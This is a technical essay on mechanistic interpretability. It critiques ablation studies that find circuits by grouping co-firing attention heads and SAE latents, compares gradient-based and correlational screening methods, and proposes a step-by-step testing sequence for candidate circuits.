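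Even a layer-matched control doesn't show that a group is specific to one behaviour. Huang compared the chosen heads' effect on copying with their effect on simple arithmetic. The difference was only weakly distinguishable from that of random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). Xu didn't compare the effects of removing a dense model's group across unrelated tasks, so the OLMo group may be important for predicting text in general.

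### A task the models could barely do

Before any ablation, OLMo got 20 of the 2,000 synthetic examples right (1%). Removing the group reduced this to 5. Accuracy has little room to fall from such a low starting point. In an extreme case from Huang, GPT-2 small got every arithmetic problem wrong, so no ablation could lower its accuracy.

Ablating the heads can still raise the loss, which shows that they affect the output but is weak evidence that they carry out induction. Neither model was predicting the repeated sequence well before the ablation. OLMo's loss on the synthetic batch was 9.5 and Pythia's was 9.9, while a model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

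The OLMo group also doesn't look like an induction circuit. The induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues described needs a second head in a later layer, but all five heads in this group are in the first layer and are labeled as attending mainly to the current token.

Removing these five heads raised the loss slightly more than removing all 16 heads in the layer (1.85 compared with 1.78), and Xu concluded that the five carry essentially all of the layer's contribution to the task. But removing five of the other 11 heads also raised the loss, by 0.60 on average. Those heads evidently affect the loss while the group is intact, so the layer's effect can't be cleanly separated into contributions from the group and from the rest.

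### A falling logit and a flat loss

Removing the Pythia group from natural text produced the largest z-score in the study, −52.5 for the correct token's logit, but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu interprets this as redundancy, in which the group matters for the correct token but later layers rebuild enough of its contribution to keep the overall predictions nearly unchanged.

The numbers have a simpler explanation. The loss is the difference between two terms:

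loss = ln(sum of exp(logit) over all tokens) − logit of the correct token

If an ablation lowers every logit by 3, both terms fall by 3, and the probabilities and loss stay the same because they depend only on differences between logits. When Xu removed the Pythia group, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 and the first term fell by 2.95, so nearly all of the drop was matched by a drop in the competing logits. The correct token's log-probability, which is the negative of the loss, therefore fell by only 0.05, although Xu describes it as falling by 3.00.

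Ablating the group changes which token the model ranks highest on some texts. A shift shared by all the logits can't explain the fall in accuracy, because it leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. Later layers may also compensate for the ablation, but showing this would require a further test such as conditional co-ablation.

The same calculation changes how to interpret the results for the other groups. In the OLMo natural-text test, the correct token's logit fell by 4.88 points, but competing tokens shared 3.44 points of that fall, so the loss rose by 1.44. In the Pythia synthetic test, the correct token's logit fell by 0.64 and the first term rose by 2.05, so most of the rise in the loss came from other tokens becoming more likely.

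Xu recommends measuring damage mainly by the correct token's logit. The logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda recommend for patching, would be safer because subtracting a competing token's logit cancels any shift common to both logits.

### The mixture-of-experts group

On natural text, the ordinary clustering of OLMoE's heads had almost no relation to their labels, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.006. Xu suspected that the pattern of co-firing depends on which experts the router chooses, so that pooling all the texts hides it. To test this, Xu described each text by its routing weights (64 for each of 16 layers), sorted the 2,000 texts into four strata by similarity of routing, and clustered the heads separately within each stratum.

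In one stratum, with 637 texts, the index rose to 0.191, about as high as in most of the dense clusterings. In the other three, it was at most 0.083. To check whether splitting the data could alone explain the rise, Xu divided the texts at random into four sets, clustered the heads in each, and kept the highest of the four indices. Over ten such partitions, this maximum averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035. The observed 0.191 was 3.05 standard deviations above that average, and none of the ten partitions reached it.

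This is reasonable evidence that sorting by routing recovers some structure. It is weaker evidence for the group that Xu ablated, because the index measures how well a whole clustering matches the labels, and only 2 of that group's 22 heads had a label.

Removing the group *lowered* the loss, by 0.65 on texts inside the stratum and by 1.25 on the other 1,363 texts. Removing random heads also lowered it, but by much less (0.08 and 0.20). If the model needed the group for texts with that kind of routing, removing it should have hurt predictions on those texts most. Xu concludes that the heads mostly add noise, and add less of it inside the stratum.

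The failure is less clear than Xu suggests. Inside the stratum, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52 and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. Xu calls the logit change an effect in the wrong direction and argues that no choice of measure could make the group pass. But under Xu's own criteria, a fall in the logit or in accuracy counts as damage. The accuracy change was well within the range of the controls, but the logit's z-score was −3.0, larger in size than the −2.7 in OLMo's synthetic test, which passed.

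The first term of the loss fell by 2.17, more than the correct token's logit did, so the correct token became *more* likely relative to its competitors. The drop in the logit is therefore not evidence that the group passes. As with Pythia, looking at the logit alone exaggerates the damage.

The fall in the loss is hard to interpret too. Outside the stratum, OLMoE's average loss was 7.65, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,100. The fall of 1.25 raised that probability to only about 1 in 600. When a model is confidently wrong, almost anything that makes it less confident lowers the loss. Removing the group may therefore have flattened the model's predictions without removing a source of errors. Accuracy on these texts rose by only 1.2 points.

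Xu tested only one mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE, so the result doesn't show that co-firing groups fail in such models generally. The group ablated there was also larger and spread over more layers than the groups found in dense models on natural text. On synthetic text, OLMoE's ordinary clustering matched the labels about as well as the dense models' did, but Xu reports no ablation of a group from that clustering. The result also doesn't suggest that mixture-of-experts models lack circuits of attention heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, which used a different method to look for heads, reports a small induction circuit in every model tested, including a mixture-of-experts model of this size, and removing the circuit destroys the behaviour in each.

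All these ablations set the heads' outputs to zero, which may be far from their normal values. Xu acknowledges that the difference between the dense models and OLMoE could reverse under a less destructive intervention.

### Attention patterns and function during training

Xu also tested whether a head's attention pattern shows that the model relies on that head. Xu took heads that share a label in the finished model and ablated them in earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

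| Checkpoint | Heads, by their final label | Strength of the pattern (30 or more earns the label) | z for loss | z for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 2 billion tokens | First-token heads | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| Pythia, 1 billion tokens | Previous-token heads | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| OLMoE, 419 billion tokens | First-token heads | 29.6 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, 838 billion tokens | First-token heads | 187 | −0.1 | −5.8 |

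After 2 billion tokens of training, the OLMo heads that would later attend to the first token did not yet do so, but removing them already lowered accuracy much more than removing random heads. In Pythia, by contrast, the previous-token heads had a sharp attention pattern after 1 billion tokens, but removing them lowered the loss without reducing accuracy. Their outputs also varied along many directions from text to text, which is another sign researchers have used to judge that a head is doing useful work. In OLMoE, the first-token pattern became six times stronger between two checkpoints, while the effect of removing the heads on accuracy barely changed.

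Xu's clustering relies on a measure of activation based on attention, so it can group two heads that become focused on the same texts, whether or not the model uses what they write.

The OLMo result does not fully support "function before pattern". Xu chose the heads by what they do at the end of training. Removing them early in training shows that the model already relied on them, but they may have been doing a different job then. Each z-score also depends on just five controls, and at most OLMoE checkpoints the loss hardly moved relative to the controls.

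### Components made of SAE latents

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) built co-firing groups from single prompts. They used Gemma 2 2B with an SAE of 16,384 latents at each layer. One prompt, for example, listed three countries with their capitals, followed by "The capital city of China is".

At each layer, they kept the latents that were among the five most active at any token of the prompt. They linked two latents in adjacent layers if the correlation between their activations across the prompt's tokens was above 0.9. They then discarded latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large collection of text, because these respond to too many unrelated things. Each group of latents that remained connected through a chain of links formed a component.

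The researchers zeroed each component's latents and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. Most components had little effect, and typically only two or three per prompt had a much larger effect than the others. When they removed a component related to China from the prompt above, the probability of "Beijing" fell from 97%, and the model's top choices became Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. When they removed a component related to capitals, the top choices were "the", "China" and "Beijing", all with low probabilities.

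They then used the components to steer the model. For example, they zeroed the China component and amplified the Nigeria component, and counted it as a success if the model answered "Abuja" when asked for China's capital. The steering prompts were worded differently from those used to find the components. The tasks covered 10 countries, 11 words to translate into three languages, and 8 verbs to change in five ways, such as into the past tense.

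| What the researchers changed | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (such as the country or word) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (such as the capital or target language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The unaltered model answered every question correctly, so these tests avoid the problem with OLMo's synthetic batch. The averages for verbs combine very different success rates. Steering towards "give the first letter" worked 81% of the time, but steering towards synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never did.

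Deng and colleagues did not test random groups of the same size. This matters less for steering than for an ordinary ablation, because amplifying random latents would be very unlikely to produce the capital of a chosen country. They also checked for general damage. After they removed the components for country facts, accuracy on the other two tasks was 93% and 100%. The verb components were much less specific. Removing them reduced accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

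However, the success rates don't measure how well co-firing works on its own, because the researchers chose components partly by ablating them and observing how the output changed, and partly by hand. For translation and verbs, a single component wasn't enough, so they combined several that seemed relevant and had large effects. They also tried 20 amplification strengths and reported the success rate of the best one on the same questions they had used to choose it. For steering between countries, success was 96% at the best strength but 22% at 2.5 times that strength.

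On country facts, using only the latent with the largest individual effect succeeded 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both together. Using the full components raised these rates by 10 to 15 percentage points. It would also have been useful to test a set of latents active on the same word but chosen without the correlations.

The approach worked less well with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what an MLP block computes from its input. Steering between languages succeeded only 27% of the time. On some prompts, the researchers could remove essentially all of the most active latents without changing the output. They suspect the missing information was in the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

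### Groups that matter, links that nobody tested

The two studies show that grouping units by co-firing can find sets whose removal or amplification changes the output, but they don't show how often this happens. Xu tested one favoured group per clustering, and Deng and colleagues found that most components had little effect. Xu also didn't ablate the heads in a group one at a time, so one or two heads could have caused most of the damage.

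A circuit also has connections, and the evidence for these is much weaker. The OLMo group from synthetic text has the strongest and most isolated couplings in Xu's study, with all ten pairs of heads positively coupled. But all five heads are in the first layer and run in parallel, so none of the couplings can reflect one head influencing another. In the OLMo group from natural text, four heads are in the first layer and six are in the second, so the same argument rules out 21 of the 45 pairs. Joint ablation can't show whether the heads in a group are connected, because it removes them all either way.

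The links between latents in Deng and colleagues' components run from one layer to the next, but two latents can easily be highly correlated across a single prompt without either influencing the other. For example, if both fire only at the prompt's single mention of "China", their correlation is exactly 1. All the word and verb components, and 8 of the 10 country components, begin in the first layer, as we would expect if many of their latents simply respond to the word.

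Deng and colleagues measured only the output, so they didn't test whether zeroing an earlier latent changes a later one. Even if it did, the result would need careful interpretation, because these SAEs describe the residual stream itself. Zeroing the earlier latent removes its direction from the stream, so a later latent that reads a similar direction will weaken even if no head or neuron in between contributed to the change. In that case, the two latents would be linked only because they describe the same signal.

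Links between attention heads can also be computed from the weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* groups heads by how well the directions one head writes to match those another reads from. Removing one group, which contained all five of the model's known induction heads, eliminated 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. Each link in this map is at least a possible route for a signal, unlike a coupling between two heads in the same layer. But this ablation also removed a whole group, so it doesn't show which routes the model uses.

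Testing the links directly would not have taken much compute for the smaller groups. In OLMo's natural-text group, only 24 pairs have heads from different layers, and path patching could test each one separately.

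## When is a co-firing map a good source of candidate circuits?

A co-firing map can't confirm a link, so its usefulness depends on how many interventions it saves a researcher and how many real links it causes her to miss.

### What a map offers

A researcher can build a co-firing map from text alone, without first choosing a behaviour and prompts that produce it, as patching requires. She can record a model's activations on a broad collection of documents and find groups she had no reason to look for, as Bhalla and colleagues did with the latents for uncertainty in scientific writing.

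One recording also adds evidence about every pair of units, whereas ablating a neuron shows only what changes downstream of that neuron.

A map can also group units that single interventions test separately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes two neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B that together write a direction pushing the model towards the word "red". Ranking neurons by their individual effects would not show that these two work together.

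A co-firing map is enough for a researcher who only wants an overview of the concepts in a collection of texts. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds two graphs. The first provides this kind of overview by recording which concepts tend to occur together across a collection. The second uses a transcoder to trace which earlier concepts appear to support which later ones in a selected passage. A claim about mechanism needs something like the second graph.

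### Gradients are cheap too

Recording activations takes much less compute than ablating units one at a time. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that the number of ablation runs grows in proportion to the number of active latents, so ablation takes a lot of compute even for small models. Attribution patching avoids most of that compute when the goal is to measure how each unit affects the output, because it scores every unit on a prompt pair in a few passes.

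Searching for a circuit with interventions doesn't strictly require a pair of prompts. When Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) had only one prompt, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, they compared each activation with zero. Their gradient estimates were accurate for most SAE latents in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, but too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Averaging the gradient over ten points improved those estimates. They also automated the choice of behaviour. A clustering method found thousands of narrow behaviours, such as predicting commas in dates, and their program searched for a circuit for each one. Co-firing maps are therefore no longer the only way to explore a model without a question in mind.

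Recent work has also made it practical to trace circuits among plain neurons, without training an SAE. Marks and colleagues had found neurons a poor choice. About 500 latents and SAE error terms explained most of Gemma-2-2B's performance on subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject), while explaining half of it took around 50,000 neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this kind of comparison should have used the neurons' own activations instead of the entries of an MLP block's output, which mix the contributions of all the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

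Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes, with RelP, which takes one. RelP holds part of each non-linear step fixed at its value for the given input, so the backward pass treats the network as linear around that input. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough. Setting everything outside the circuit to its mean left the behaviour almost intact, and setting the circuit itself to its mean almost eliminated the behaviour. They chose the neurons on 300 prompt pairs and tested them on 40 others.

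A complete map of links takes a separate backward pass for every target on every text, because each pass starts from one target and shows how every earlier unit affects it. Arora and colleagues limited the work by starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which form up to 500,000 pairs. Keeping about 100,000 of these connections preserved over 80% of the behaviour, so even a circuit with few neurons can have far more connections than anyone could read. (The paper describes the 100,000 as 10% of the candidates, but by its own count they are at least 20%.)

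A researcher who has a behaviour and a way to measure it should therefore usually screen with gradients. Guo and colleagues' comparison on held-out prompts also favours gradients, at least over simple correlation. Co-firing still takes less compute when a researcher wants candidate links across the whole model and has no particular output in mind.

A co-firing map may also help group neurons that a gradient-based method has already selected. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations altered the model's top answer. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field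 needs principled ways to cluster them. Clustering by co-firing is one option, provided the recordings include text other than questions about state capitals. On those questions alone, the "say a capital" neurons may be active every time, in which case their firing would not help identify which neurons belong with them.

### A screening example

Suppose there are 1,000 possible links between units, of which 20 are real. A co-firing screen that keeps 80% of the real links and 5% of the others leaves 65 links to test, 16 real and 49 not. About a quarter of these are real, compared with 2% of the original 1,000. The screen saves 935 tests but misses 4 real links.

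The shortlist also reduces the number of false links she accepts because of errors in the tests. Suppose patching confirms every real link but wrongly confirms 5% of the others. Testing all 1,000 links would give her 20 real links and 49 false ones, while testing only the 65 gives her 16 real links and two or three false ones. This benefit depends on the two methods making unrelated mistakes. Massive activations can violate that condition by making the same latents stand out in both co-firing data and single ablations.

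The result gets worse when real links are rarer or when the screen can't detect some kinds of link. In the last two rows of the table, 8 of the 20 real links are suppressions or links to dormant backups, which a search for frequent co-firing misses no matter how it is tuned.

| Possible links | Real links | Screen | Links to test | Real links among them | Real links lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
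| 1,000 | 20 | Catches 80%, passes 5% of the others | 65 | 16 (25%) | 4 |
| 100,000 | 20 | Same | 5,015 | 16 (0.3%) | 4 |
| 1,000 | 20, of which 8 are undetectable | Same, for the detectable links | About 59 | About 10 (16%) | About 10 |
| 1,000 | 20, of which 8 are undetectable | Looser: catches 95%, passes 20% of the others | About 207 | About 11 (5%) | About 9 |

With 100,000 possible links, the screen still cuts the number left to test by 95%, but only about one in 300 links on the shortlist is real. To get back to a shortlist of 65 links with 16 real ones, the screen could pass only about one in 2,000 of the links that aren't real.

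Undetectable links are a more serious problem, because no threshold can recover them. Loosening the screen in the last row adds almost 150 tests and finds about two more real links. The links that are still missed aren't a random sample. If they are mostly suppressions, the researcher may conclude that units in this network only excite one another.

She could estimate how many real links the screen rejected by testing a sample of the rejected links, but this takes many tests. In the original example, 4 of the 935 rejected links are real, so a random sample of 100 would miss all four about 64% of the time. The two ablation studies of co-firing groups don't provide realistic rates for this calculation because neither tested individual links.

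### Selecting latents by their correlation with success

Correlation has worked well as a first step in steering. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) recorded SAE latents while a model generated answers, and correlated each latent's activation with whether the answer was correct. It selected the latent with the highest positive correlation in each layer, then steered the model by adding these latents' directions, each scaled to the latent's average activation on correct answers.

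The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and HarmBench (used here to measure how often the model refuses harmful requests). Figures are percentages, with standard deviations over five runs.

| How the researchers chose the change | MMLU | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.2 ± 0.0 | 46.6 ± 2.8 |
| Latents chosen by correlation | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 73.8 ± 8.8 |
| Latents chosen by mutual information | 55.0 ± 0.9 | 65.4 ± 14.3 |
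| Latents chosen by Fisher information, which needs gradients | 52.8 ± 0.6 | 45.9 ± 1.8 |
| Difference between average activations, without an SAE | 55.1 ± 1.0 | 43.1 ± 29.0 |
| Fine-tuning the model | 55.8 ± 0.1 | Not reported |

Correlation clearly did better than Fisher information, but its lead over mutual information on MMLU was smaller than the variation between runs. Selecting latents by correlation and evaluating them on 4,000 examples took about nine minutes on one graphics card, with no backward passes.

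The controls don't show how much better correlated latents are than random latents that leave the model able to answer properly. Accuracy on MMLU fell to 6.3% with randomly chosen latents and to 6.2% with shuffled labels. Both are far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although Cho and colleagues describe them as close to chance. Steering must have stopped the model from answering properly in these runs.

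A variant of the method provides a rare measurement of how often latents selected by correlation also pass an intervention test. It kept a latent only if steering with it improved the model's validation performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of 31 latents passed for HarmBench and 24 of 31 for MMLU, but only 5 of 31 passed for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The reliability of a correlational shortlist can therefore vary widely between tasks, even with the same model and procedure.

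In one run at the standard strength, steering raised refusals of harmful requests from 46% to 60%, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 2% to 22%. Across runs, steering lowered average accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 54% to 40%, with large variation between runs.

CorrSteer correlates latents with a chosen outcome, not with each other, so its success provides little evidence about links between units. It does support the idea that easily computed correlations can supply candidates worth testing.

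### Finding attention heads from SAE codes

O'Neill and Bui (2024) came closer to using a co-firing map in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*. They trained a small SAE on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads, using only ten prompts. Five were normal examples of a task, and five were similar prompts altered to have no correct answer. For each head and prompt, they kept only the index of the most active latent, which they called a code.

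One version of the method looks for heads whose codes appear only on the normal prompts. The other counts pairs of codes that occur together in two heads on normal prompts but never on altered ones, and ranks heads higher if they belong to many such pairs. The resulting rankings were compared with published circuits for three tasks: IOI, completing a date range, and predicting argument names in the documentation of Python code. The method separated circuit heads from other heads better than ACDC and two other search methods, except that ACDC did better in the paired version of the Python task. The method took seconds, compared with hours for ACDC.

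They also tested whether the chosen heads could perform the task with every other head's output replaced by its value on a corrupted prompt:

| Heads left intact | IOI: logit difference | Date ranges: probability of valid minus invalid years |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 3.55 | 77.0% |
| Published circuit | 4.11 (26 heads) | 71.3% (9 heads) |
| Circuit from SAE codes | 3.62 (40 heads) | 76.5% (29 heads) |
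| Random heads from outside that circuit | −2.23 (40 heads) | −37.9% (29 heads) |

The random sets are a weak comparison because they exclude every head the method chose. Edge attribution patching is a better comparison and about as fast, and the circuits from SAE codes matched or beat it at every size. But O'Neill and Bui set the final size of their circuits by choosing the cut-off that agreed best with the published ones, which a researcher studying a new behaviour can't do. The date-range circuit also included several heads in the last two layers that earlier researchers had left out because they attributed that work to MLP blocks. O'Neill and Bui leave open whether these heads do anything useful.

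This screen had much better starting odds than the 2% in the earlier example, because the published IOI circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads, or 18%. It also depended on carefully chosen prompts, and the results were considerably worse when unrelated sentences replaced the altered prompts. The researcher must therefore choose a behaviour and write contrasting prompts, just as she would for patching, so the method lacks one of the main advantages of a co-firing map. It did find both heads that make the correct name less likely in IOI, which ACDC had difficulty finding.

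### Combining co-firing with the weights

In a 2025 article on circuit tracing, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers used co-activation to filter connections rather than to propose them. They studied cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and write to several later ones. Virtual weights connect these latents just as they connect neurons. Because millions of latents share the residual stream, many pairs have large virtual weights by accident, even if they never fire together and the connection never matters. The researchers call these accidental connections interference.

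To reduce it, they multiplied each virtual weight V by a statistic from recorded activations. For an earlier latent i and a later latent j with activations a_i and a_j:

adjusted weight = V × average(a_i × a_j) / average(a_j)

The fraction is the average activation of i on tokens where j fires, weighted by how strongly j fires. If the two never fire together, the adjusted weight is zero, however large V is.

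The researchers judged the result by example. For a latent that makes the model say the name of a game, the largest raw weights led to many unrelated latents, while many more of the largest adjusted weights led to latents that made sense. They did not report how often the adjusted weights predict the effects of interventions. The article reports a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted influence and the measured effect that ablating one latent has on another, but that figure is for graphs of single prompts, not for adjusted weights.

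The adjustment can also reverse the ranking of the original weights. Suppose one pair has V = 0.2 and the earlier latent's typical activation is 1, while another pair has V = 0.01 and a typical activation of 50. The adjusted weights are 0.2 and 0.5, so the second pair ranks higher even though its original weight is 20 times smaller. Anthropic's researchers found many connections like the second one. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the result depends on which texts supplied the co-activation data. If i suppresses j so well that they never fire together, the adjusted weight is zero, so the map omits the most effective suppression.

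Virtual weights and co-firing complement each other, because a virtual weight can show that a route exists and co-firing shows whether both ends are ever active at the same time. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 follow-up, explains that weights are the most natural way to describe a network across all contexts, but are hard to read directly because a neuron contributes to several features. Narrowing the inputs also helps. In the 2025 article, most of the connections between latents active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems made sense without any co-activation adjustment.

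### A testing sequence

A co-firing map may suggest that unit A drives unit B, or that a group of units forms a circuit. A researcher can test this by following the steps below in order. The early steps use only recordings and weights, so she can apply them to thousands of candidates and intervene only on those that remain.

1. Split the data before mining. Divide the texts into three parts, keeping each document whole because tokens from the same document are not independent. Mine the first part and check the candidates on the second. A search over millions of pairs will always turn up some flukes, and this removes many of them at almost no cost. Reject a candidate if its association falls to about the chance level in the second part. Leave the third part unopened.

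2. Stratify by likely confounders, such as the current token, its position, the type of text or the activity of an earlier unit. Recalculate the association within each stratum. Reject the link if A and B fire together no more often than chance in every stratum where both of them vary. Don't stratify by units that lie between A and B, because this can hide a real influence. Units that respond to the same word will fail as a link, but they may still be parallel copies, so keep them as a group for the joint ablation.

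3. Compare the candidates with a null. Shuffle each unit's recordings between texts of the same stratum, which preserves how often the unit fires but breaks its ties to other units, then repeat the whole search. If the real data give 65 candidates and the shuffled data give 40 on average, chance could account for most of the list. Reject a candidate if its score is no higher than the best scores that the shuffled data routinely produce.

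4. Check that the weights allow a path. Reject the link if A comes after B, if both are in the same layer and run in parallel, or if A is at a later token than B. For two neurons at the same token, compare the product of their weight vectors with the products for random pairs. A product near zero rules out a direct link, though not a route through other units. A large product isn't confirmation, because of interference.

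5. Patch the proposed link. Change only A's contribution to B's input, using values from other real texts, and measure B instead of the model's answer. Remove A's contribution where both units fire, and add it where A is silent. Look at individual inputs as well as the average, in case increases and decreases cancel. Reject the direct link if B changes no more than it does after the same patch from other earlier units that are equally active on those inputs. If ablating A changes B but the path patch doesn't, the influence is indirect and the map needs a different link.

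6. Ablate the group jointly. Even if each link holds, the group may not matter to the behaviour, and redundant units may show their effect only when they are removed together. Compare the damage with matched random controls and with the damage from each unit alone. Reject the group if its effect is within the range of the controls. If one unit accounts for nearly all the damage, the evidence supports that unit and not the group.

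7. Repeat the interventions on the third part of the data. By this stage the researcher has chosen thresholds, replacement values and measures after seeing results, and any of these choices may have favoured the candidate. Fix them all before opening the new texts. Reject the candidate as a general circuit if the effect disappears or reverses. Some failures will only show that a unit is tied to particular words. Marks and colleagues left out the first third of their circuits when they tested them on new sentences, because early units often respond to specific tokens and the new sentences contained different ones. A candidate that fails for this reason can survive as a narrower claim about those words, which then needs its own fresh test.
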